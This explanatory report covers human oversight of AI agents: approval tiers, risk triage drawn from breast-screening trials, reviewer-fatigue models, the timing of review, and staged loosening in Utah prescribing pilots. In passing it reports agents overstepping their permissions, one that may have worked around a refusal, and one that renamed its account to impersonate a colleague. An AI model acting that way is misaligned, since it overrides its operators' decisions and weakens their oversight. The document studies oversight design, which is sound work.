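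The security page suggests letting a reviewer approve a narrow pattern once, after which the agent can repeat it. The retailer might approve all refunds under $50 where the courier's record shows a lost parcel. AWS warns against approving a whole type of action without limits, since that removes human oversight from all of it. It also recommends making these approvals revocable, and either excluding riskier actions or having someone reconfirm them at set intervals. A narrow approval differs from clicking "don't ask again" in the middle of a task, because someone has thought about the pattern and its limits.

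Both pages also say that if nobody answers in time, the request should go to another reviewer or the system should fall back to something safe, usually blocking the action. That is sensible for most account closures. But if a thief is using the account, leaving it open overnight is unsafe, so the retailer would need a different fallback, such as temporarily freezing new orders.

Neither page reports measurements of whether its tiers work. They are still useful as checklists, particularly for an organisation that has never written down which actions need approval. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, adds a good rule for changing the tiers later, which is to widen the agent's authority within one class of action at a time and not count evidence from one class towards another. For example, a year of accurate refunds would be no reason to let the agent close accounts. Jarmak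 also keeps a minimum set of actions that always need approval.

### Evidence from breast screening

The best evidence on sorting cases by risk comes from medicine. In European breast-screening programmes, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The MASAI trial in southwest Sweden tested whether AI could select which mammograms needed a second reading.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes how the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to the usual two readings without AI. In the AI group, software gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read the 7.2% that scored 10. The radiologists could see the scores. The software also marked anything suspicious on scans scoring 8 or more, but the radiologists were told to turn on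 these marks only at the end of their reading.

Finding more cancers alone wouldn't have shown that this was safe, because the extra cancers might have been harmless while more dangerous ones were missed. The trial therefore mainly measured interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due, or within two years of a woman's last screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results, and Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the numbers of cases.

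| | AI-supported screening | Two readings without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |

In the AI group, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers than in the other group, with almost no increase in false alarms. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the other.

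The result for interval cancers is less clear. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial was designed to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and narrowly did. This gives good reason to think that AI-supported screening is no worse on this measure, but doesn't prove that it is better.

The scores and marks are a more likely explanation for the extra cancers found than the sorting, because taking the second radiologist away from more than 90% of scans should, if anything, lead to more misses. Hernström and colleagues showed radiologists the scores to counter the tendency to miss rare targets. A radiologist who knows that a scan comes from a group where cancer is fairly common should be readier to report something, and one reading a low-risk scan should be less likely to raise a false alarm. The radiologists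 had instructions to recall women whose scans were in the very highest risk group unless the finding was obviously a false alarm, and they recalled only 38.9% of them, so they weren't simply obeying the software.

Other studies suggest that MASAI's increase in cancers found is unusual. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a meta-analysis of more than a million examinations, found that detection with AI was essentially the same as with two human readings (a ratio of 1.01). MASAI was the one clear outlier among the studies that used AI to sort scans. Sorting cut the initial readings in these studies by 44% to 70%. An organisation that copies this approach should therefore expect to save a lot of work at about the same catch rate, without counting on an improvement.

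The most useful lesson for people overseeing agents is that extra checks don't have to be spread evenly. If the retailer has two people approve every closure, it could probably reserve the second person for the riskiest ones. It could also show reviewers the risk score, but it would have to test whether this makes them think harder or just accept the score. MASAI also shows that an organisation can test its sorting properly by randomly assigning cases to the old and new arrangements, then waiting to see what was missed under each.

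The trial is much weaker evidence for letting low-risk actions go unreviewed, because a radiologist read every scan. Sorting mammograms is also easier than sorting an agent's actions. Mammograms are all the same kind of image, whereas an agent's actions change whenever it gets a new tool or a new version of its model. Fraudsters learn what gets through, and an agent may find another route when something blocks its first attempt, but tumours don't adapt to avoid detection. The Swedish researchers could also use a cancer registry to find out what screening had missed, while the retailer may never learn that a customer it locked out was honest.

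Even risk scores for mammograms need adjusting when they are used at a new site. The makers of the software used in MASAI had calibrated it to put about a tenth of scans in each risk group, but only 7.2% of scans in the trial got the top score. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a trial run of Google's mammography AI at 12 sites, where the incoming scans differed so much from the earlier ones that the researchers had to reset the threshold. An organisation that buys a risk classifier for its agents should expect to adjust the threshold too, and to check it again after each major change to the agent.

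### What the sorter misses

The main objection to targeted review is that a person never sees the mistakes the sorter fails to flag. A Spanish trial shows how much this can matter. According to OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis*, the trial processed scans from 31,301 women in two ways. In one, two radiologists read every scan without AI. In the other, software declared 19,917 low-risk scans normal without anyone looking at them, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support.

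The two approaches together found 252 cancers. The software had sorted 11 of these as low risk, so no radiologist working under the AI arrangement would have seen them. But the AI arrangement missed 24 of the 252 overall, with 64% fewer readings, while the radiologists who read everything without AI missed 54. The AI arrangement also recalled more women, 5.5% instead of 4.8%, which failed the trial's test for an acceptable increase. These figures exclude cancers that both approaches missed.

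Whether the sorter's misses are acceptable depends on how well reviewers do without it. The share of errors that targeted review stops is the share the sorter selects multiplied by the share of those that reviewers catch. Suppose reviewers catch 80% of the errors the sorter sends them. If they would catch 60% when reading everything, the sorter has to select at least 75% of the errors for targeted review to do as well. If they would catch only 13.6%, as in Anthropic's trial, it has to select at least 17%.

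People don't reliably catch what an automated check misses. The testers in Anthropic's trial caught almost nothing that the check had missed, though careful reviewers could have done better.

However, the calculation assumes that people review selected cases better, which isn't guaranteed. Yan's participants caught slightly fewer bad actions after a model had removed many of the sound ones from their queue. If the retailer shortens the queue but keeps the same uninformative screen, it may save time without catching any more mistakes.

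A sorter with a blind spot will usually miss the same kind of case every time, while a tired reviewer misses different things on different days. This also makes the sorter's misses worse in one respect, because a small mistake can build up into a large loss and an attacker can look for the blind spot. The retailer can reasonably let a classifier decide which $40 refunds look odd, but it should send its most serious decisions, such as a $4,000 payment, to a person whatever score they get.

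These blind spots are hard to find by testing the sorter on mistakes that people have already caught. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared the version of the software that MASAI used with a newer one. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, which screening had not found, the share stayed at about 45%. Some of those cancers may not have been visible at the time, in which case no sorter could have flagged them all. But testing the software only on cancers that radiologists had found would have shown a clear improvement and missed the lack of progress on interval cancers.

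Anthropic's 52 real cases of overreach may have the same problem, since the miss rate doesn't include dangerous actions that nobody noticed. In the Spanish trial, the researchers knew about the 11 cancers among the low-risk scans only because radiologists had also read those scans. The retailer can get similar information with much less work if someone reads a small random sample of the refunds that its sorter lets through.

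## Limiting reviews to the number people can do well

Each day the retailer's reviewer must now read 20 account closures, 10 large payments, a sample of refunds and whatever the classifier flags. Each of these may be worth reviewing, but one person has to read them all, and people read less carefully as the day goes on. Past some point, sending a reviewer more decisions can let more harmful ones through.

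Reviewer capacity is the number of reviews a person can do before their judgement starts to suffer, which is often lower than the number they have time for. A reviewer who spends six minutes on each case could finish 80 in an eight-hour day, but may have stopped reading closely long before the 80th. In Anthropic's trial, testers caught far fewer dangerous commands late in a session than early on.

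### A model of a tiring reviewer

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models how a tiring reviewer affects the safety of a coding agent. In the model, the chance that the reviewer catches a dangerous action on the nth review is:

r = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02·max(0, n − C))

If the reviewer's capacity, C, is 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first 25 reviews. The catch rate then falls by two percentage points with each review, reaching 50% at the 50th and 20% at the 65th, and stays at 20% after that.

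Turan applied this formula to 125 actions that a coding agent might propose, such as installing a package or deploying code to a test site. Fixed rules scored the clear cases for risk, and a language model scored the rest. Actions that scored above a threshold went to the simulated reviewer, and the others ran without review. Lowering the threshold means that fewer dangerous actions skip review, but it also tires the reviewer. Turan tried different thresholds to see which let the fewest dangerous actions through:

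| Reviewer's capacity | Share of actions sent under the safest policy | Dangerous actions let through under that policy | Dangerous actions let through when everything is sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

With a capacity of 25, the safest policy sent 64% of actions to the reviewer and let through 42% of the 83 dangerous ones (about 35). Sending every action to the reviewer let through 57% (about 47).

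The safest policy still sent the reviewer 80 actions, more than three times their capacity. This is because two-thirds of Turan's actions were dangerous, and a tired reviewer who catches a fifth of them is better than no reviewer. So an organisation should stop adding reviews when the harm from tiring its reviewers further outweighs what the extra reviews catch, which may be after they begin to tire.

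The study's main weakness is that Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than measuring it in real people. Any curve that falls steeply enough will make reviewing everything look bad, so the model shows what would follow from a given level of fatigue but doesn't establish how much fatigue reviewers have. All the results also come from the same 125 actions, which Turan chose for their difficulty and labelled alone, so we can infer very little from the percentages about a workplace where one action in a hundred is harmful.

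Turan also tested whether reviewers agree on which actions are risky, using three AI personas instead of people. One was set up to be cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance. Their agreement was moderate, with a kappa of 0.52, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The pragmatic persona called 87 actions safe and the cautious one only 45. Human reviewers might agree more or less.

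### How long the retailer's queue should be

The same formula roughly estimates how many decisions the retailer should send. Suppose 10 of a day's 1,000 decisions are harmful, and the retailer has one reviewer with a capacity of 25. The sorter puts the riskiest-looking decisions in the queue, so a short queue contains a high share of harmful ones, and a longer queue includes a few more. Suppose also that the harmful decisions are spread evenly through the queue. The numbers in the second column are invented for illustration.

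| Decisions sent | Harmful ones among them | Average catch rate | Harmful ones caught | Sent but missed | Never sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 6 | 100% | 6.0 | 0 | 4 |
| 50 | 8 | 87% | 7.0 | 1.0 | 2 |
| 100 | 9 | 56% | 5.0 | 4.0 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 24% | 2.4 | 7.6 | 0 |

Of these four options, sending 50 decisions is the safest. Doubling that to 100 adds one more harmful decision to the queue, but the reviewer misses three more. Reviewing all 1,000 catches fewer than half as many harmful decisions as reviewing the top 25.

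In practice, a fresh reviewer wouldn't catch everything. If they caught 60%, and fatigue reduced that rate in the same proportion, each total would be 40% lower and 50 would still be the best choice.

Extra reviews therefore take up the reviewer's time and can also make them miss more errors in other reviews. If the retailer sends only its 20 closures and 10 large payments, the average catch rate in this model is 99%. If it adds 20 suspicious refunds, the rate drops to 87%. On the earlier figures, 2% of closures are wrong and each wrong one costs $5,000, so the extra missed closures would cost the retailer about $240 a day. A wrong refund costs only $60, so adding the refunds makes sense only if at least 23% of them are wrong. Including the cost of the reviewer's time and of the extra wrong large payments they would miss would raise that threshold.

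The retailer can avoid most of this loss by having the reviewer check closures and large payments first. If the reviewer in the worked example went through all 1,000 decisions in order of risk, they would still catch all six harmful ones in the first 25, and would catch about 7.9 by the end of the day instead of 2.4. Long queues reduce the number caught so much in this model because harmless decisions come before harmful ones.

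Ordering the queue by risk is easy and worth doing, but decisions arrive throughout the day, and the reviewer can't put a closure that arrives at 4 p.m. first unless everything else waits for it. One compromise is to review in two batches a day and take the riskiest decisions in each batch first. The sorter will also put some harmful decisions near the end because they look routine.

### Research on learning to defer

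Computer scientists call the problem of deciding when a model should hand a case to a person "learning to defer". An older method, from 1970, hands over a case when the model isn't confident enough. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, explain that learning-to-defer methods also estimate how likely the person is to be right. If a case is hard for the model but even harder for the person, the model should keep it.

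Most of this research assumes that a person's accuracy stays the same however many cases they get. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption. Its system, FALCON, decides whether to hand over a case based on the case itself and how many the person has already handled. During training, it learns by trial and error when to hand over a case, while keeping the person's total share of the work within a set range. It can therefore send a hard case to someone who is fresh but handle an equally hard one itself later, when the person is tired.

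Zhang and colleagues tested FALCON on four sets of images, including colon tissue slides and photographs labelled by emotion. They used simulated people whose accuracy rose briefly as they warmed up and then declined. FALCON beat four earlier methods on all four sets. Its accuracy, averaged over different splits of the work between the model and the person, was about 1 to 3 percentage points higher than that of the best earlier method.

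FALCON's advantage was larger when people tired faster. On one set of everyday images, with each method trained for the fatigue pattern it would face, FALCON beat the best competing method by 0.8 points when people hardly tired and by 5 points when they tired rapidly. This suggests that tracking a reviewer's workload is worthwhile mainly when fatigue is severe.

Zhang and colleagues also tried a fatigue curve from real mammogram readers, whose recall (the share of cancers they found) fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings. FALCON still did best, although the people in this test were simulated too. The curve matters more than this result for setting a limit on reviews, because it is much gentler than Turan's.

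If the retailer's reviewer declined steadily from 78% to 66% over 100 reviews, they would catch 4.6 harmful decisions in a queue of 25, 6.0 in a queue of 50 and 6.5 in a queue of 100. The retailer should then send 100 decisions rather than 50. The right limit therefore depends heavily on how quickly its own reviewers tire, and copying the 25 from Turan's model would be a mistake. Mammogram readers are specialists with a single task, so a busy employee approving an agent's actions may well tire faster.

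Neither model estimates how long people need to recover. In Turan's model, the reviewer never recovers, and Zhang and colleagues assume that people recover only between sessions. Both models also treat every case as equally tiring, though reviewing 25 disputed account closures is surely more tiring than reviewing 25 small refunds.

Alves and colleagues treat capacity more simply, as a fixed number of cases that each person can handle in a batch. Their system, DeCCaF, estimates how likely each person is to judge each case correctly, then finds the best way to divide the batch within everyone's limits. Without limits, the obvious solution would be to send every case to the best person, who couldn't handle them all. The organisation sets the limits when it assigns the work, so they can change from day to day as people take leave or work different shifts.

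The test used synthetic bank account applications. One model flagged possible fraud, and DeCCaF divided the alerts between a second model and nine simulated analysts. DeCCaF reduced the cost of mistakes by an average of 8.4%. It did better than its main rival in five of six scenarios, and there was no clear winner in the sixth. But random assignment did about as well as that rival in three of the scenarios. Since a sophisticated way of assigning cases may do no better than a random one, a company has good reason to compare them before relying on it.

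DeCCaF's analysts don't get worse as they approach their limits, so the experiment can't show where to set those limits. Alves and colleagues warn that a system like this could give the hardest cases to the best analysts, whose results would then look worse than other analysts'. They suggest occasionally giving all analysts randomly chosen cases to compare them fairly.

In this research, the person usually decides the case instead of the model, so automation bias is less of a problem than when someone approves an agent's action. The results are therefore better evidence about how to divide work than about how many errors a reviewer will catch.

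### How much review an agent needs

Two agents that make the same number of mistakes can need very different amounts of review. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 16 AI systems on 750 medical audit cases. One question was whether a patient in intensive care had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system searched the patient's records, gave a verdict and stated how confident it was. If its confidence was above a threshold, the verdict stood; otherwise the case would go to a clinician.

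Chatrath and colleagues define reliability as the share of cases that the system and its reviewers get right together:

reliability = share accepted × accuracy on accepted cases + share reviewed × reviewers' success rate

They used half of the cases to find the threshold that needed the least review to reach a target reliability. They then tested that threshold on the other half, and it passed only if they could be 95% confident that reliability met the target.

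GPT-5.4 got 72.8% of cases right on its own and Claude Sonnet 5 got 72.5%. But to reach 76% reliability, GPT-5.4 needed people to review 39.2% of its cases, while Sonnet 5 needed only 29.6% reviewed. A department with 1,000 cases a week would have 96 fewer cases to review each week if it chose Sonnet 5.

The difference comes from how well each system's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. For a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, Sonnet 5's confidence was higher for the right one about 68% of the time, compared with 60% for GPT-5.4 and 50% for a coin flip. Neither result is very good, but the gap between them was enough to avoid a quarter of the reviews.

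The exact percentages depend on which thresholds each model's stated confidence levels allow. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated only five different levels of confidence across the cases used to set thresholds, and it could reach the target only by sending every case to a person. Qwen 3.7 Plus and MiniMax M3 were equally accurate, and Qwen's confidence was a better guide to its mistakes. But Qwen needed almost twice as much review because the nearest threshold it could use was much stricter than necessary. Chatrath and colleagues therefore recommend comparing systems at several targets.

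A more serious limitation is that no clinicians actually reviewed cases. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers would get 90% of their cases right, however many they received. When they assumed 80% instead, the share needing review rose to 68.8% for GPT-5.4 and 41.6% for Sonnet 5. If reviewers do worse than expected, the organisation has to send them more cases to reach its target, which could tire them and make them do worse still.

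Still, anyone choosing an agent should ask how well its confidence predicts its errors, as well as how often it is right. The retailer could use that confidence to decide which refunds a person reviews, but closures and large payments should always go to a person.

### When there is too much to review

If an organisation has no plan for when the review queue gets too long, its reviewers will probably work faster. The log will still show that they reviewed everything, which makes this response the easiest to overlook and probably the worst. Pausing the agent, narrowing its authority, adding reviewers and improving the sorter are all better responses.

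Pausing is the quickest option. The retailer could limit reviews to 50 a day. After that, the agent would keep sending small refunds but hold any decision that needs a person until the next day. Urgent cases would still need a safe fallback.

Pausing works well for a sudden rush, such as the week after a courier strike, but it doesn't help if there is always too much work. If 40 decisions a day need review and the reviewer can do 30 well, 50 will be waiting after five working days, and customers will start to complain. Managers will then be tempted to tell the reviewer to hurry.

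Narrowing the agent's authority reduces the number of decisions that need review. For example, the retailer could stop the agent from closing accounts and let it only suspend new orders for 48 hours. A wrongful suspension does much less harm than a wrongful closure, so fewer of these decisions would be worth reviewing. The software around the agent should enforce the new limit, as *Agent-Native Applications* proposes, so that the limit holds even if the agent tries to exceed it.

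Narrowing the agent's authority means it gets less done. If it can no longer close accounts, an employee has to deal with the ones that should be closed, which may take longer than reviewing the agent's decisions did. Narrowing its authority saves the most work when a milder action would be enough in most cases.

Adding reviewers helps if they divide the queue between them. In the worked example, one person reviewing a queue of 50 decisions would catch seven of the eight harmful ones, while two people reviewing 25 each would catch all eight. Four people could share 100 decisions and catch nine. Catching the tenth would take 40 people, because it could be anywhere in the full 1,000. It may well be worth paying for a second reviewer, but almost certainly not for a fortieth. If two reviewers both had to approve every decision in the queue of 50, each would still have 50 to read and would tire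 as quickly as one person working alone.

Improving the sorter can help as much as adding a reviewer. If the retailer's sorter placed all eight harmful decisions in the first 25, instead of six of them, one person would catch all eight. A newer model may not be enough. When Turan used a stronger model to score the coding actions, the average error rate among those that ran without review fell only from 37.3% to 35.1%.

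Giving the sorter better information may help more. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had an AI model go through 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the mistake before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. They also describe another published run, in which an agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where to find some code. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply.

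A sorter that looked for contradictions like this could flag a run even when the agent was confident. But Wang and colleagues studied only failed runs, so their study doesn't show how often successful runs contain similar contradictions. If these are common in successful runs too, the sorter would raise many false alarms and lengthen the queue. The retailer should first try it on old cases and check how many harmful decisions end up in the first 25 or 50 cases, which its reviewer will read most carefully.

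## Placing review before, during or after the agent's work

A reviewer who can do 50 good reviews a day also has to choose when to do them. Suppose the retailer asks its agent to close every account that has had no orders for two years, and the agent finds 400. It counts only online orders, so customers who order by phone look inactive. It also mistypes one account number. The timing of the review largely determines whether the reviewer notices either mistake.

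| When a person steps in | What they can catch | What they will probably miss | When it is too late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting limits beforehand | Mass closures, with a cap of 50 a day | The wrong customers, if they fit under the cap | Once the agent does something nobody foresaw |
| Approving the plan | That the plan ignores phone orders | The mistyped account number | Once the agent departs from the plan |
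| Approving one closure | The mistyped number | The phone orders, because each closure looks correct | If an earlier step did the damage |
| Watching the agent work | An agent that is stuck or going too fast | One slip among hundreds of steps | If the action finishes before anyone can react |
| Reviewing the full list before any account closes | That most of the customers on it order by phone | Anything the agent did while making the list | If making the list already affected customers |
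| Checking after the closures | Problems that only customers know about | Customers who leave without complaining | For harm that nobody can repair |

For this job, it makes sense to cap the closures, approve the plan and then check the full list, which might take an hour or two. Approving 400 closures one at a time, at six minutes each, would take 40 hours, and the reviewer could still miss the phone customers.

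Many people already combine several of these kinds of review. In the survey reported in *Let the Agent Do It?*, 69% of software practitioners said they interrupt or redirect their agents, 52% check the result at the end, 51% set limits in advance and 31% review changes step by step. But 40% also said they let agents run with little active monitoring.

### Limits set beforehand

The strictest limits ban an action outright. For example, Anthropic designed Claude Code's auto mode never to approve sending a company's code or secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants to send them has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Organisations can also add their own bans.

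People often set much looser limits on agents than they may realise. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let it run some shell commands without asking. Anthropic found that 5% allowed every command, and another 43% allowed any command that starts Python or a similar program, which is nearly as permissive because a Python program can do almost anything.

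Limits on where an agent can work don't ensure that it does only what the user wanted. One developer in *Let the Agent Do It?* gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project. The agent also changed other projects, which its permissions allowed.

Asking users to write their own rules may not help much. In Yan's simulated day of email and travel, another group of participants set rules in advance. *Let the Agent Do It?* reports that they blocked less overreach than people who were asked to approve each action. Most of their rules told the agent to ask, and when it did, they approved most of the overreach. This is a poor test of firm bans, but it suggests that an organisation shouldn't expect untrained users to write good limits.

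*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what developers do. It draws on interviews with 17 experienced users of coding agents, 12 of whom worked at the same company as the researchers. Some developers put a lot of effort into lists of forbidden actions and a standing file of instructions, while others used the default settings. The limits they set depended on which failures they had seen or could imagine, so a new user will probably set worse ones.

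### Approving the plan

Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of single permission requests. They probably read plans more carefully, but other factors could explain much of the gap.

A developer may reject a sound plan because they prefer another, for example when there are several good ways to reorganise a program. A rejection may also just be a request for one change, since the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed often went back and forth with an agent over a plan. Most permission prompts, however, give developers little to disagree about.

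A plan also contains many decisions. If a user has an independent 3% chance of objecting to each step of a 16-step plan, they will reject about 39% of such plans without being any more careful than with single requests. Real steps aren't independent, but users would probably still reject plans much more often than single requests, even if they paid the same attention to both.

People could reject 39% of plans and still approve most of the faulty ones. To learn whether people catch more mistakes in plans, someone would have to plant faults in them and count how many of those faults people notice, as Anthropic did with permission prompts.

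The closest experiment, *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), had mixed results. In a simulation, 248 people used an agent for six everyday tasks, such as booking a flight or making a credit card payment. The agent wrote a plan and then carried it out step by step. Involving people in these stages helped fix imperfect plans and mistakes in carrying them out. But it didn't help people judge when to trust the result, possibly because wrong plans still looked plausible. It also took more mental effort, left people less confident in their decisions and made the plan worse in some tasks.

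When people edit plans, the equivalent of a false alarm is spoiling a sound plan. Suppose that 10 plans in 100 are faulty, and that people repair half of the faulty ones but spoil 5% of the sound ones. They would repair five plans and spoil between four and five. If a better agent wrote only five faulty plans in 100, the same people would repair two or three and still spoil nearly five. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that an organisation should ask for people's input where they know something the agent doesn't, such as how phone orders work. He and colleagues also recommend fitting people's involvement to the task and the user.

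Approving a plan can also make people careless later. Several developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues treated the plan as an accurate account of what the agent had done, and checked the plan instead of the code. They would miss mistakes the agent made in carrying out a good plan. The retailer's reviewer should compare the final list with the plan they approved, even if the plan was excellent.

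### Approving a single action

Just before an action runs, the reviewer can see the actual account number or payment instead of a general intention. This is also the last chance to stop an irreversible action, though people often fail to use it when there are many prompts.

Even this approval can come too late. If the agent closes the accounts first and asks only before emailing the customers, a reviewer who refuses the email leaves the customers locked out and uninformed. The retailer should have the agent ask before the first step that does harm.

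A refusal may also fail to prevent what the reviewer objected to. One practitioner in *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which then stopped asking but carried on working. The practitioner couldn't tell whether Codex had found an acceptable alternative or a way around the refusal. Software should therefore let reviewers choose between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. Otherwise, an agent that is refused permission to close a customer's account might cancel all the customer's orders instead.

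A reviewer can check the steps that later work depends on, instead of approving every action or only the result. *Let the Agent Do It?* cites a study in which 48 participants preferred confirming intermediate steps to confirming only at the end, because an early mistake can spread and force the user to start again. Their preference doesn't show that they catch more mistakes this way, but the reasoning is sound. For the dormant accounts, the best time to check is after the agent has finished the list and before it writes 400 emails.

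### Watching and interrupting

People approve fewer actions in advance as they get used to an agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), a study of millions of interactions, found that new Claude Code users let every action run without approval in about 20% of sessions. Among users with around 750 sessions, this rose to over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns (the stretches of work between Claude starting and stopping), compared with 5% for new users.

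Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, which seems right. Someone who approves each action can correct Claude by refusing one, so they rarely need to interrupt, but someone who lets everything run has to interrupt to change anything before Claude stops.

But the figures don't show that the new strategy catches more errors, because the study didn't count the errors that either group missed. Experienced users may interrupt more because they give Claude harder tasks. Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, so part of the rise in automatic approval may come from people changing a setting they never liked. People who distrust Claude may also stop using it long before their 750th session, which would make experienced users look more trusting even if nobody had changed their mind.

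Many interruptions also have nothing to do with errors. Some users stop Claude because they have had enough help, want to do the next step themselves or have changed the requirements. Overall, about a third of interruptions supply missing context or a correction. If the same share applies to experienced users, they interrupt Claude for these reasons in about 3% of turns.

A fall in interventions isn't necessarily a bad sign. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. An organisation therefore can't tell how well its staff oversee agents by counting how often they step in.

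Claude also does much of the stopping itself. Kostov's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)* reproduces the study's finding that on the most complex tasks, Claude stops to ask for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupt it. This is useful, but Anthropic warns that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or fail to stop at the right moments. The measure counts stops regardless of what they are about, so an agent could do well on it by asking ten questions about file names and none about deleting a database.

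The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed rarely watched their agents work. They glanced at the agent's reasoning or noticed when a run took unusually long. Some found that correcting an agent that had gone wrong didn't help it recover, so they stopped it and started again. People can interrupt now and then without watching closely, so this is consistent with the survey in which 69% said they interrupt or redirect agents. The interviews took place in mid-2025, when these developers were giving agents fairly small tasks. Watching may matter more for a task that takes hours, but it is also much harder to keep up.

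Worse, the most serious failures may be the hardest to notice. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, used 163,487 Reddit posts to identify 23 ways in which agents depart from what users expect, such as overstepping their authority or misreporting what they did. They then asked 73 experienced users about these failures. Users thought the failures they rated as more severe were also harder to notice. The researchers collected opinions rather than testing what people notice, but the results are a good reason not to rely on watching agents to prevent the worst outcomes.

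Interrupting also requires time to react. Half of Claude Code's turns last less than about 45 seconds, and an agent can delete a table of customers much faster than that. The longest turns last over 45 minutes, and few people will watch for that long. The retailer could have the agent announce each batch of closures an hour before carrying it out, so that a reviewer who noticed a problem would have time to stop the batch.

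### Checking finished work

A person can often review a complete batch before it has any effect. Programmers do this when they read an agent's proposed code change before adding it to the product. A reviewer who has the retailer's whole list of 400 accounts can sort and count them, which is impossible when the accounts arrive one at a time. If 250 of the customers have never placed an online order, the problem is fairly obvious.

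The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed talked about this kind of review more than any other. One read and approved every line, while others relied on automated tests or skimmed the changes. Reviewing an agent's code was slow because they hadn't written it, and after each fix they felt they had to reread everything in case the agent had changed something else.

Reading everything doesn't help much if the reviewer can't judge it. One developer released a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding it all "looked legit".

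A batch review also doesn't cover what the agent did while preparing the batch. If the agent emailed all 400 customers to ask whether they still wanted their accounts, the phone customers will have received a worrying message before anyone saw the list. The retailer should stop the agent from contacting customers until a person has approved the batch.

Checks after release can find mistakes that nobody inside the organisation knew to look for. The retailer may learn about the phone customers only when they call to complain. Since some will leave without complaining, it should also contact a random sample of the people whose accounts it closed. And it should keep closed accounts restorable for a few months, because a late check is much more useful if someone can still repair the damage.

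People could check much of what agents do afterwards. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of the actions agents take through its public programming interface are irreversible. If that is roughly right, an organisation could have a person approve every irreversible action beforehand and leave more than 99% of actions for later review. But Claude made the estimate from individual actions, with limited knowledge of what happened next. Some reversible actions, such as closing an account, would also need approval beforehand.

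### Loosening review in stages

An organisation can start by approving every decision, then move to reviewing decisions afterwards as evidence builds up. In October 2026, Utah approved a pilot in which an AI system from the company Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reports three stages of review. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, a physician reviews each decision after it is made. After that, a physician checks only a weekly sample. Throughout all three stages, the AI can choose only from a short list, set beforehand, of treatments that patients apply to the skin.

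Moving to the second stage saves the physician little work, since someone still reviews every case. Its main benefits are that patients get prescriptions sooner and the company sees how the AI does without a physician correcting it first. But wrong prescriptions can reach patients. That risk may be reasonable for a mild cream if the physician reviews each case within a day or so, but not for a drug whose first dose could do serious harm.

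One hundred cases isn't much evidence about rare mistakes. An AI that made a dangerous mistake in 2% of cases would still have a 13% chance of making none in the first 100. If a physician found no dangerous mistakes in all 500 cases, Utah could be 95% confident that the true rate was below about 0.6%. But this assumes the physician catches every mistake. If the physician catches only 60% of them, the limit rises to about 1%.

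The number of cases also shouldn't be the only test for moving on. If 100 patients signed up in one weekend, the first stage could end before anyone knew whether the treatments had worked or irritated their skin. It would be better to require three things at each step:

- enough cases to rule out an unacceptable rate of serious mistakes
- enough time for harm to show up
- a test showing that the reviewer can catch mistakes

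The reviewed cases also have to resemble those that come next. An earlier Utah pilot, in which Doctronic's AI renews existing prescriptions, meets this requirement better. According to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a physician has to check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, and then about 10% of prescriptions get a random safety review.

A weekly sample can reveal a common problem but is slow to find a rare one. Suppose the acne AI issues 200 prescriptions a week and a physician checks 20 of them. If an update to the AI raised its error rate from 1% to 5%, ten patients a week would get a wrong prescription, and the sample would include at least one of them in 64% of weeks. But even at the old rate of 1%, it would include one in 18% of weeks. So after finding one minor error, the physician should check many more cases, perhaps 100 the following week, before anyone concludes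 that the AI has got worse.

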